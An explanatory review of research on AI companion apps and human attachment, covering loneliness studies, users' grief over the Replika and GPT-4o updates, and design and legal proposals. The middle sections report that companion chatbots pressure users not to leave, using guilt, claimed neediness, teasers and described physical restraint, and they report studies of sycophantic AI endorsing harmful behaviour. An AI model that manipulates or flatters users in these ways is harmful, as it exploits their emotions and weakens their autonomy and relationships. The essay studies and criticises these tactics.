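Dropout makes the results harder to interpret. Nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the team had recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy and had used Character.AI less intensively at the start than those who didn't, and were more often single. The researchers corrected for these differences but couldn't correct for any they hadn't measured. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this is weak evidence that participants became less happy, because those who returned were less happy to begin with.

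### Long-term users who answered once

*Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Chinese companion app users, had contrasting results on social life. People who felt more attached to their companion were less lonely (−0.32), more satisfied with their lives (0.41) and clearer about who they were (0.51). All three were associated with a more active social life offline.

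The researchers interviewed 10 users and then surveyed 612 people once, between March and May 2025, so the study did not follow anyone over time, despite its title. In the review of research on conversational AI, Yan warns that surveying people who have used an app for a long time does not make a study long-term. Satisfied, sociable people may simply stay with an app and feel warmly about it.

It is also unclear how many participants were long-term users. The researchers required at least six months of continuous use, but 38.6% of participants reported three months or less. A quarter had a PhD and 23% were over 65, which is also surprising for people recruited through social media and companion app forums. I would give the survey little weight.

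The interviews are more useful because they show how both outcomes could happen. One user said the companion had taught them to joke with colleagues and that they had become more willing to speak up offline. Another said that during arguments, "I retreat to the app because it never argues back."

### Does AI take time away from people?

Only random assignment can show whether AI use reduces contact with other people. Two recent experiments used it and measured people's social lives, though neither lasted more than a month.

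In the larger study, which took place in France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the experiment included 12,365 adults, about half in each group. Participants in the AI group enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

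The French experiment is the best evidence so far that AI conversations can cause withdrawal, and it doesn't contradict the smaller experiments. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on social health, but their trial of 183 people was too small to rule out a modest one. The French experiment could detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small effect could be statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues mostly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so they could not have detected a harm that both kinds caused.

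It is less clear that the AI was responsible. Participants had to talk about personal matters every day, which may have made them dwell on their problems. Fréget told Osmonbekov that conversations with AI might prolong rumination and make people a little less inclined to go out. Keeping a diary might do that too. In the Canadian experiment with Sam, students who texted the chatbot ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal. A comparison group in the French study that wrote a diary every day would have shown how much of the effect came from AI.

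In the other experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and a comparison group to do so for one day. They also installed software that blocked more than thirty assistants.

Those who gave it up for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also saw other people in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). The gap in daily social interactions widened over the two weeks. Their working hours, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

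Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these people, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not companion users. The most likely explanation is that they asked people for help instead. In the final survey, 7.7% of those who had given up AI for two weeks said they had turned to others for something they would normally have asked AI. Another 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Equal shares of people (42%) reported an improvement in their social lives and little or no change.

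Owen's first question to the chatbot was about severance pay. Without the chatbot, he might have asked his sister, and she would have learned about the layoffs. Arriaga and colleagues recommend in their model that avoidant people start depending on someone, and asking for practical help is probably the easiest way for Owen to do that. The everyday questions that AI takes over could therefore matter more for him than affection from a companion, though Zhao and colleagues did not compare avoidant people with others.

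Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had given up AI for longer was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. But 76% of that group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the comparison group, so the two groups may no longer have been similar.

Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have expected to feel better. At follow-up, people who had gone without AI for two weeks reported spending less time on it than the comparison group did (0.43 standard deviations), but ChatGPT records from the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. The records are imprecise and exclude other chatbots, but if people overstated how much their AI use had changed, they may have overstated other changes too.

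The researchers found that loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily hours of use made no difference. This could mean that AI gradually replaces more of people's social contact. Early adopters may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to how long they have used AI.

### Do people bring new expectations to each other?

The evidence on expectations is much thinner. The clearest finding is that people carry expectations from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a new chatbot, Study Bot, which remembered earlier sessions. The researchers call Study Bot generic, though its instructions described it as an AI companion.

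Each week, participants answered the same questions about Study Bot as they had about their own companion. The figures below show how many points higher they rated their own companion on a 7-point scale.

| Week | Attachment | Intensity of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

Ratings of Study Bot fell in the second week and then recovered. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can quickly develop the kind of relationship they have with their own companion, because the gap between the two closed on 16 of 22 measures. A gap remained throughout on the questions about intensity, such as whether the companion was irreplaceable. But the attachment gap was almost as small after one conversation as after four, and the figures look more like a good first impression that wore off and came back than a bond that grew. Only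 84 people were left by the fourth week, and those who disliked Study Bot were probably the most likely to leave.

In the first week, people who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly, before they had any history with it. This may be because some people give everything high ratings, or because people form a working model of chatbots and apply it to the next one. For AI to reinforce insecurity by changing expectations, people would also have to apply what they learn from chatbots to other people.

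*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* comes closer to testing this, with three surveys of the same Chinese students. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in one survey were slightly more anxious about social interaction in the next (0.16), and more anxious students were later lonelier (about 0.2). We would expect this pattern if an undemanding chatbot made people seem harder to deal with.

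The same study found that students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were slightly less lonely in the third, after accounting for anxiety. Chatbots might therefore comfort students while making them more nervous around people. The researchers say that socially anxious students may instead be turning to AI for support, and that their results do not establish cause and effect. Being nervous in conversation is also different from fearing abandonment.

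Romantic relationships would be a better place to look. Folk and Dunn used answers about breakups and new relationships to account for stressful events, but did not test whether chatbot use affected either. Their data might show whether people were more likely to separate in the four months after their social chatbot use rose. Even if they were, chatbot use might not be the cause, because people often know that a relationship is failing long before it ends, and some of them will have been talking to a chatbot about it.

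## What happens when an app changes or resists a goodbye

Dana can reach her companion at 2 a.m. only because a company keeps it running, and the company can change its manner, limit her access or shut it down. Attachment theorists attribute anxiety more to inconsistent care than to steady care, so a companion that is warm for a year and then turns cold might harm her more than constant availability would. Some apps also pressure users who try to leave, which could make the bond feel insecure in another way.

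### Two updates that users mourned

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reportedly reach sexual content in the app. Replika's maker, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who wrote about sexual rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators who posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the change, Luka let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

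In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and flattered users less. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes the petitions that followed under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, then scheduled its final shutdown for February 2026.

De Freitas, Castelo and two co-authors treated both updates as natural experiments in *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. They collected 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update and classified their tone. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports these results:

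| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Seasonal change does not explain the reaction to the Replika update. In the 2024 version of their analysis, De Freitas and colleagues found that the share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points after users lost erotic roleplay in early 2023. The share hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. The 11-point estimate is less than half the figure in the later version, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

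The percentages describe posts, though, and the mix of people posting may have changed. In the study's 2024 version, posts in the Replika communities rose from roughly 90 a day to more than 370. Suppose 1,000 users each write one post a month, and 13% of those posts are negative. Then an update deeply upsets 100 of the users, who each write four negative posts that month, while the other 900 post as before. The share of negative posts rises to about 40%, more than the study found, although 90% of users feel the same as they did before the update.

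Some of the negativity was also ordinary consumer anger, because people had lost erotic roleplay, a feature of a subscription that cost up to $300 for lifetime access. Sadness was the most common emotion in posts after the update, but its lead over anger, fear and surprise could easily be chance. In a study of the GPT-4o protest, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts and, according to The Decoder, found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of them. Lai concluded that attachment alone did not drive the protest, and that people objected above all to being forced to switch.

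Still, a minority seem to have suffered a real loss. De Freitas reports that, with both apps, people who had written about the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back. The researchers relied on what people wrote, not on clinical assessments, and Reddit attracts the keenest users. De Freitas told Boles that the reaction is probably due partly to personal differences, such as having fewer friends offline, and partly to the design of the apps.

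### Mourning or disappointment?

People complain when any product they like gets worse, so the researchers also tried to separate grief from disappointment. With help from Replika's chief executive, they recruited 120 users from the company's official Reddit and Discord communities. Participants imagined that each of seven things no longer existed: their Replika, a pet, and their favorite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. They rated how disappointed they would be, and then how much they would mourn the loss and feel that life had less meaning.

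Participants expected to be equally disappointed about losing Replika and losing their favorite app (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than any other product, including their favorite brand (47), though less than a pet (75). So "mourning" captures something that "disappointment" does not, at least among enthusiasts, about half of whom considered their Replika a partner.

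The hours a week people spent with a thing explained more of the variation in how much they expected to mourn it (17%) than the kind of thing it was (6%). Habit could therefore explain much of the expected mourning, as it seemed to explain much of the separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. People also don't always predict their feelings accurately. Cohen's Israeli television viewers expected to feel something like a breakup if their favorite character went off the air, but most presumably coped.

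De Freitas and colleagues think an update can feel like a death, even when the app still works and the conversation history is intact, because users see the updated companion as someone else. They draw on studies of how people judge whether someone, such as a relative with a brain disease, is still the same person. Changes in moral character or personality affect these judgments more than lost memories do. By this reasoning, if Dana's companion still remembered her landlord and every quarrel with her boyfriend but had turned curt, it would seem like a stranger to her.

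*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) hypothesizes that users mourn only if an update disrupts several of the companion's distinctive features at once and they cannot fit the changes into their existing picture of it. This hypothesis would explain why most updates don't upset people.

### Is a sudden update inconsistent care?

De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates may induce anxious attachment by making a trusted source of support unreliable. The comparison with inconsistent parents is loose, because a companion that changes once in two years is more like a partner who moves out.

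The companies' response fits the theory better. Anxious people keep pleading with a partner partly because it sometimes works. Users of both apps protested and got their old companions back, which could teach an anxious person to protest harder next time. But Coca-Cola's customers also complained until the company brought back the old recipe in 1985, so successful protest alone doesn't show anxious attachment.

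Some apps add a random delay before a reply, according to Scientific American. This comes closer to inconsistent care because it makes the reward unpredictable. If Dana sometimes got an answer in two seconds and sometimes in two minutes, she might start to watch the screen the way she watches her boyfriend's messages. Nobody seems to have tested whether such delays affect anxious people more than others.

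Measures that protect users can also cut them off from a companion. After a wrongful-death lawsuit, Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day, banned open-ended chats for them and began to phase out their access. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes young users flooding forums with grief over losing the only "person" who listened to them. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) predicts more such endings as regulators require companies to protect vulnerable users.

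### How apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the window. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later." These phrases appeared in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A company that wants to keep people in the app therefore gets a clear signal that they are about to leave, often from its most engaged users.

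The researchers tested how six apps respond to that signal. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat, with four messages followed by a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They ran 200 of these chats per app and classified the replies by hand.

| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
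| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37%. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium add-ons at the time, unlike the others. Its result shows that an AI companion can let people leave without resisting.

It is less clear that the other companies intended this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which are created by users. A character written as a jealous vampire may resist a goodbye because its creator wanted it to. The researchers say they do not know whether the behavior comes from developers' instructions, training or something else.

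They then tested the lines in a controlled experiment. In it, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion running on GPT-4, then chose and sent a goodbye. Each person got one randomly assigned reply and could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. The table shows their behavior alongside how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
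|---|---|---|---|
| Plain good wishes | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to need the user ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hints at something still to tell | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The experiment left out a rarer one, ignoring the goodbye altogether.)

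Every tactic kept people longer than plain good wishes did. The researchers report up to 14 times more engagement, but that ratio is so large because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. The most effective line gained the app about 80 seconds. That is small for one evening, although it could add up for someone who says goodbye every night. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who needed to leave.

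### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

After the experiment, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and eager to continue they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained why hinting at something untold kept people chatting, and anger explained part of the extra messages after all the tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. In a later experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and did not change enjoyment.

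The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote at least one more message after the chatbot replied to their goodbye. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person, whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, said they would be back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Angry people mostly sent a short correction and left, which is why they wrote more messages but didn't stay longer.

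People also disliked the cruder tactics. In one test, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and imagined that it came from their own companion app. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the claim to need the user and 74 after the grabbed arm. The hint did not raise it. A company that cares about its reputation would therefore drop the possessive replies and use the hint, which keeps people chatting longest and bothers them least.

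### Does a needy chatbot make people want to look after it?

De Freitas has a theory of why a companion can be hard to leave. Psychologists describe an attachment system, which makes people seek comfort when they are upset, and a caregiving system, which makes them give comfort when someone else seems upset. A chatbot that claims to be lonely appeals to the caregiving system, so a user who logs off gives up a source of comfort and also leaves someone who seems to need them. De Freitas thinks this could draw people away from friends and family, who do not get the care that goes to the app. Elderly people who have lost a spouse or a pet might be especially vulnerable.

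People can feel responsible for software. Children in the 1990s grieved when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) studied 582 posts about mental health that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021, and describe users who felt they had to attend to the chatbot's needs and emotions. But the posts came from a Reddit forum for Replika users, where you would expect to find such people, so they can't show how common the feeling is.

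The farewell experiment gives little support to the theory that an urge to give care keeps people in the chat. The chatbot's claim to need the user produced the fewest extra messages of the five tactics, and guilt did not explain its effect, whereas the theory predicts that this tactic would work best and that guilt would explain why. The researchers had expected this result, because 15 minutes is too short to feel much obligation. More than half of the people who wrote back to the needy reply were polite, and a few tried to reassure the chatbot, but good manners would produce the same replies without any urge to give care.

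De Freitas offers two predictions that would test the theory properly. The simpler one is that needy replies should hold people longer once they are attached to the companion. An experimenter could create that attachment, for instance by giving a randomly chosen group a month of personalized conversations, and then compare:

amplification = (extra messages that a needy reply draws from attached users) − (extra messages that it draws from new users)

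People who had known the chatbot for 15 minutes sent 0.7 more messages after the needy reply than after a plain goodbye. If people who had known it for a month sent 2 more, the amplification would be 1.3, and the theory would have passed a real test. The researchers compared chats of 5 and 15 minutes and found no difference, but they used only the reply that hints at something untold. That reply works through curiosity, so its effect shouldn't depend on attachment.

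If De Freitas is right, people who feel responsible for the AI, or guilty about leaving it, should also see less of other people than users who don't, even after researchers account for how much comfort they get from it. This is a weaker test, because someone with nobody else to look after might well start looking after a chatbot. Researchers would need to know which came first, so a single survey couldn't settle it.

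An app that invites care isn't necessarily bad for people. Li suspected that students who texted a stranger became less lonely partly because they could look after someone. De Freitas objects specifically to using apparent distress to stop a person from leaving.

### Companions that act jealous or possessive

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list "high attachment anxiety" among the traits that could make a companion harmful. They mean the chatbot's behavior, such as objecting jealously when the user spends time with other people, and take no position on whether it feels anything. They attribute such traits to models learning from text that expresses them, companies training or selecting models for engagement, and designers wanting believable characters. They say the trait could leave users with less freedom to run their own lives and poorer relationships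 with other people.

This is analysis rather than measurement, and the researchers describe it as speculative. They collected harmful traits from news reports, expert discussion and science fiction, and included those they found plausible. Their definition of harm is still useful for judging any companion. They ask whether people are worse off than they would have been without it, and whether they are worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A jealous companion that helps Dana sleep might pass the first test and still fail the second.

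The farewell audit comes closest to measuring this. The apps' chatbots claimed to need the user in 21% of the manipulative replies and threatened to hold them back in 13%, or about 80 and 50 of the 1,000 goodbyes that researchers sent to the five apps that used such tactics. After one of the experiments, participants on Reddit called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive," and some compared it to controlling ex-partners. But the audit covered only goodbyes after four messages, so it can't show how often a companion objects when a user mentions a date, or whether it does so more after a year.

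### What would this do to Dana?

Possessive replies resemble a kind of care that theorists blame for attachment anxiety. Mikulincer and colleagues trace hyperactivation of the attachment system partly to caregivers who punish independence, and a chatbot that sends sulky replies whenever Dana leaves for dinner with a friend mildly punishes hers. She might conclude that leaving hurts people who love her. She might also learn that leaving is safe, because the chatbot is just as friendly the next evening and nothing bad has come of her going out.

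Dana may also like the clinging more than most people do. MacNeill and DiTommaso found that anxious viewers' favorite television characters were more apprehensive and tense than other people's. To someone who fears that nobody wants her, "Please don't leave" could sound like proof that somebody does. In the experiments, needy replies didn't work through enjoyment on average, but a minority could still have enjoyed them a great deal. In Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app* (2025), De Freitas similarly compares users who stay with an app that harms them to people in abusive relationships, who may be preoccupied with being the center of attention and put the companion's needs above their own.

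All of this is inference, because none of these studies reports results by attachment style. The farewell experiments recorded emotions but not anxiety or avoidance toward other people. The grief study came closest. It separated out users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner, and it found that Replika users in a romantic relationship with their companion felt closer to it than those who were just friends with it. Both measure attachment to the AI, which doesn't establish a person's attachment style, since a secure person can love a chatbot and grieve for it and an anxious person may not care for one at all.

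Owen would probably delete an app that claimed it couldn't live without him. If many users are like him, such apps will lose their avoidant users and keep the anxious ones. A survey of the remaining users would find high attachment anxiety even if the app had never made anyone more anxious.

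## Design choices and rules that could change the outcome

Two companion apps might both answer Dana at 2 a.m. but differ in other ways. One might message her at noon to say it misses her, while the other waits for her to write, suggests that her boyfriend is probably asleep and wishes her good night. Attachment theory gives reasons to expect different results after a year. Companies choose most of these features, and lawmakers have begun to restrict some of them for minors.

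The randomized tests of warmth, memory and goodbyes did not report results by attachment style. The predictions below for people like Dana and Owen combine average effects with theory, so some will probably be wrong.

### Warmth, memory and messages the AI sends first

Companies set a chatbot's tone through training and written instructions. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment to the AI peaked at a moderately warm setting, a little warmer than a typical 2025 model. Chatbots seem to be moving toward that level of warmth. Across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

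A cooler tone would probably weaken the average user's bond with the AI. But Dana might take a formal reply at 2 a.m. as one more rejection and go back to messaging her boyfriend. Owen, who opened the app because it felt like a tool, would probably welcome the change, but he could then use the app for years without feeling that he had confided in anyone.

Designers could also try to make chatbots kind without having them seek a bond. "That sounds like a frightening day" is kind, whereas "I was so worried about you" invites Dana to look after the chatbot. We can't tell from the trial which of the two makes people attached, because its warm chatbots did both.

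Kirk and colleagues note that major providers now let users choose a friendly or a professional tone. Dana would presumably pick the friendliest tone and Owen the driest, but neither choice would necessarily make them more secure.

Memory saves details of earlier conversations and gives them to the model before it replies. It had little effect in the trial, although participants clearly noticed it, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory might matter more over a year of shared history than over a month of short chats.

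For Dana, memory would make the companion harder to replace. It would also let the companion point out that her boyfriend was asleep on all eleven nights she feared a breakup. She could check that, unlike a general reassurance. Owen might find it intrusive if the app brought up last week's confession. Without memory, he might confide more because the app couldn't later bring up what he typed, but he would get no practice at being known by someone.

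Messages the AI sends first are riskier for Dana. A companion that checks on her all day resembles the caregivers who help whether or not the child needs it, and she might start waiting for its messages as she waits for her boyfriend's. Owen would probably delete an app that asked him at lunch how he was feeling, but he might keep one that reminded him of the deadline for his severance paperwork.

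Kai, the therapeutic chatbot, also messaged its users every day, and anxiously attached students still gained from it, so daily messages probably aren't harmful in themselves. But every Kai user got them, so the trial can't show whether they helped. The purpose of the messages may matter more than their number, because Kai's messages led students to an exercise, whereas a message like "I miss you" leads only to more chatting.

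### Limits, breaks and goodbyes

A time limit ends the conversation after, say, an hour, while a break reminder only suggests stopping. Both give users a chance to find out that they can manage without the app. Dana loses that practice if the companion is always there. But if the limit cuts her off while she is panicking, it will feel like being hung up on. Owen may like a limit because it keeps the relationship at a distance he finds comfortable, so it may do little to change him.

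Most people would never reach the limits that lawmakers have chosen. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and lonely students in the Kai trial averaged about 18, so a cap of two hours a day would rarely have affected participants in either trial. Teenagers on Character.AI may be different. Limits on use would also stop secure users about as often as anxious ones, because Wang and colleagues found almost no link between anxious or avoidant attachment and the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT.

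ChatGPT users whom researchers paid to give up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, which is some indirect evidence for cutting down. But giving up an assistant is very different from having a nightly limit on a companion. In Conroy's phone experiment, removing a partner's photo made people feel less secure, so limiting access to a companion might also do harm. If companions work similarly, a limit that exists from the first day should hurt less than one that a company adds once people depend on the app.

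Many laws also require reminders that the chatbot is not human. Heng and Zhang found that among their Chinese participants, attachment anxiety was linked to problematic use only in people who saw AI as humanlike. A reminder might therefore protect Dana if it changed how she saw the chatbot, but it may well not change her view, because she already knows it isn't human. A reminder could even make Owen use the app more, since the avoidant students Lin and Hou interviewed confided in ChatGPT partly because it wasn't a person.

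Goodbyes have the best direct evidence of any feature here, from the randomized farewell experiment. The user loses nothing when the companion replies with plain good wishes, though the company loses some engagement. For Dana, a plain goodbye removes the suggestion that leaving hurts someone. Owen is likely to find clinginess off-putting, so a plain goodbye might make him a little more willing to come back and talk.

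### Disagreeing with the user and pointing toward other people

Chatbots tend to agree with people, and this affects people's relationships. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on chatbots for minors, describes research by Stanford computer scientists on this sycophancy. AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such AI more and wanted to use it again.

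This is more relevant to attachment than most results on loneliness, because it concerns whether people make up after a quarrel. Suppose Dana's boyfriend is short with her at breakfast and she asks the app who is to blame. If it sides with her, she is less likely to apologize for the four messages that woke him, and he is more likely to pull away. The app might tell Owen he is right not to burden his sister. The study measured what people were willing to do right after a conversation, so it can't show whether their relationships got worse.

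Wang and colleagues advise designers to put honesty before affirmation, especially for anxious users, who trusted ChatGPT more than other users did. De Freitas wants companions to keep validating users. A companion can follow both recommendations by validating a user's feelings while questioning their interpretation. For example, it could tell someone upset about an unanswered text that the feeling makes sense, but that the other person is probably asleep. Getting a model to do this reliably is difficult, because steering a chatbot toward warmth also made it more sycophantic in Kirk and colleagues' study.

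Wang and colleagues also want chatbots to encourage users to turn to people who can return their care, while still acknowledging how they feel. This is probably the most important feature for Owen, provided the encouragement is matter-of-fact. "Does your sister know about the layoffs?" might work where "You should open up more" would not. For Dana, the timing matters more. At 2 a.m. she is already contacting someone far too often, and a prompt to reach out could lead her to send a fifth message. At noon, it would be useful to suggest that she see a friend or calmly ask her boyfriend how he'd like to handle late messages.

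Kai prompted its users to notice the people in their lives, but it also gave them exercises and other features, so the prompts may not have mattered. De Freitas cites a six-week study of college students in which a wellness-oriented companion reduced loneliness and made users feel more connected to their university than students without the app. That counts against the view that any companion must pull people away from others. The study doesn't show which feature caused these effects, and feeling connected to a university is very different from trusting a particular person.

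### Warning users before a companion changes

A company could announce a new personality weeks ahead, explain what will change, let users try it, and keep the old version available for a while. Replika's users got no such transition, and neither did ChatGPT's in August 2025. If people mourn because the updated companion seems like a stranger, a gradual change might make it seem like the same companion in a different mood.

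Advance notice won't prevent sadness, and Dana might spend a month dreading the date. But it makes the withdrawal predictable instead of unexplained, and it gives people time to say goodbye and find support elsewhere. Owen would mainly want to know whether the new version could still do what he uses it for.

### Exercises from attachment-based therapy

Emotionally Focused Therapy is an attachment-based treatment in which a therapist helps people, often couples, notice the fears behind their reactions and express them more directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that chatbots borrow some of its techniques, including grounding exercises and helping people recognize their own patterns. A grounding exercise directs a person's attention to their breathing or surroundings to interrupt rising panic, and a chatbot could coach a user through one before continuing an emotionally charged conversation.

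When Dana types that her boyfriend is ignoring her, the app might ask her to breathe slowly for two minutes, then ask what she is afraid his silence means and whether she felt this way last Thursday. If she calms down before getting any reassurance, she learns that she can do so without it, which she couldn't learn from an instant "He loves you." She might also feel that the app is brushing her off, so it should probably acknowledge her distress first.

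Grounding would do less for Owen, who isn't visibly panicking. He might benefit more from an exercise that helps him put a feeling into words and then draft a message to his sister.

For avoidant users, Wang and colleagues instead recommend respecting their wish for autonomy. The chatbot would explain its reasoning step by step and give sources, so that users become competent without depending on it. This is a sensible way to teach, but by Arriaga and colleagues' model it may suit anxious users better, since they are the ones who lack confidence in themselves. Dana might gain more than Owen from working out her budget with step-by-step help. Owen already manages well alone, and an app that makes him better at it could leave his avoidance unchanged.

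The Kai trial is again the most relevant evidence, but it is only suggestive, because cognitive behavioral therapy focuses more on thoughts and habits than on attachment.

### Should a companion always be there?

De Freitas recommends that designers keep companions consistently available, validating and empathic. Designers would also remove features that make a companion unreliable, such as abrupt updates and inconsistent responses in a crisis, and features that exploit the user's care, such as guilt and pretended distress at a goodbye. Wang and colleagues want chatbots to set boundaries when a conversation shifts from practical to emotional matters. They don't propose limiting the hours a chatbot is available, but they would have it hold back in emotional conversations, where De Freitas wants it to be dependable.

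Part of the disagreement arises because De Freitas writes about AI companions, which people choose for emotional support, while Wang and colleagues write about ChatGPT. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and ends up describing a divorce never decided to use it for emotional support. De Freitas also worries that a companion will fail its users, while Wang and colleagues worry that users will trust ChatGPT too much.

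The rest depends on whether a user who can count on an AI becomes more willing to count on people, which the existing studies don't settle. A companion with a fixed limit that users know about can still be dependable, like a shop that closes at nine every night, but not if it cuts a user off in the middle of a panic. On present evidence, it seems better to keep brief help available at any hour, discourage very long sessions and never withdraw during a crisis.

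### Does the app need to know the user's attachment style?

Many of these features might help Dana and put Owen off, or the reverse. A company could try to give each of them a different version by inferring their attachment style from what they write. Wang and colleagues found that more anxious users used more emotional words, with a correlation of 0.31. That isn't much to go on. Suppose a program sorted users into the more and less anxious halves using only their emotional words, and that both measures followed a bell curve. It would be right for

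share sorted correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(0.31) ÷ π ≈ 0.60

or 60% of people, when a coin toss would get 50%. Modern language models could probably do better, since Wang and colleagues cite research in which they inferred psychological traits from short texts more accurately than human judges.

Wang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that detects when a user needs reassurance and then puts up a paywall. They suggest that regulators consider banning such profiling for commercial purposes. At a minimum, they want companies to disclose it, ideally on a page where users can see and correct how the system has classified them. Companies could instead ask users to fill in the short questionnaire, which has only 12 statements. This is less intrusive because users know what the company has learned.

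### What OpenAI has backed

OpenAI has publicly accepted some limits on emotional reliance, at least for minors. In early 2026, it and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots for minors. They dropped it after child-safety groups objected to its content and to the process. OpenAI then supported California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10. The company said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

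Backing a rule is weaker evidence than a test showing that a chatbot follows it. SB 1119 will require companies that let minors use their companions to publish a general description of how they prevent certain behaviors, including encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The companies must also test their chatbots for harms and submit to independent audits. But the audit reports that the attorney general obtains will be confidential, so parents will find it easier to learn what a company intends to do than how well its safeguards work.

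### What the laws require

The laws already in force mostly concern disclosure and crises. New York's Article 47 has applied since November 5, 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires companion operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services and regularly disclose that the companion is an AI. California's SB 243 has imposed similar duties since January 1, 2026, and also requires break reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. These crisis rules address one of the failures that De Freitas wants designers to fix, but they don't cover most of the choices above.

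Two newer laws protect people under 18 from certain AI companion features or behaviors. California's SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviors it lists, and parents can change its default settings. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of banned feature.

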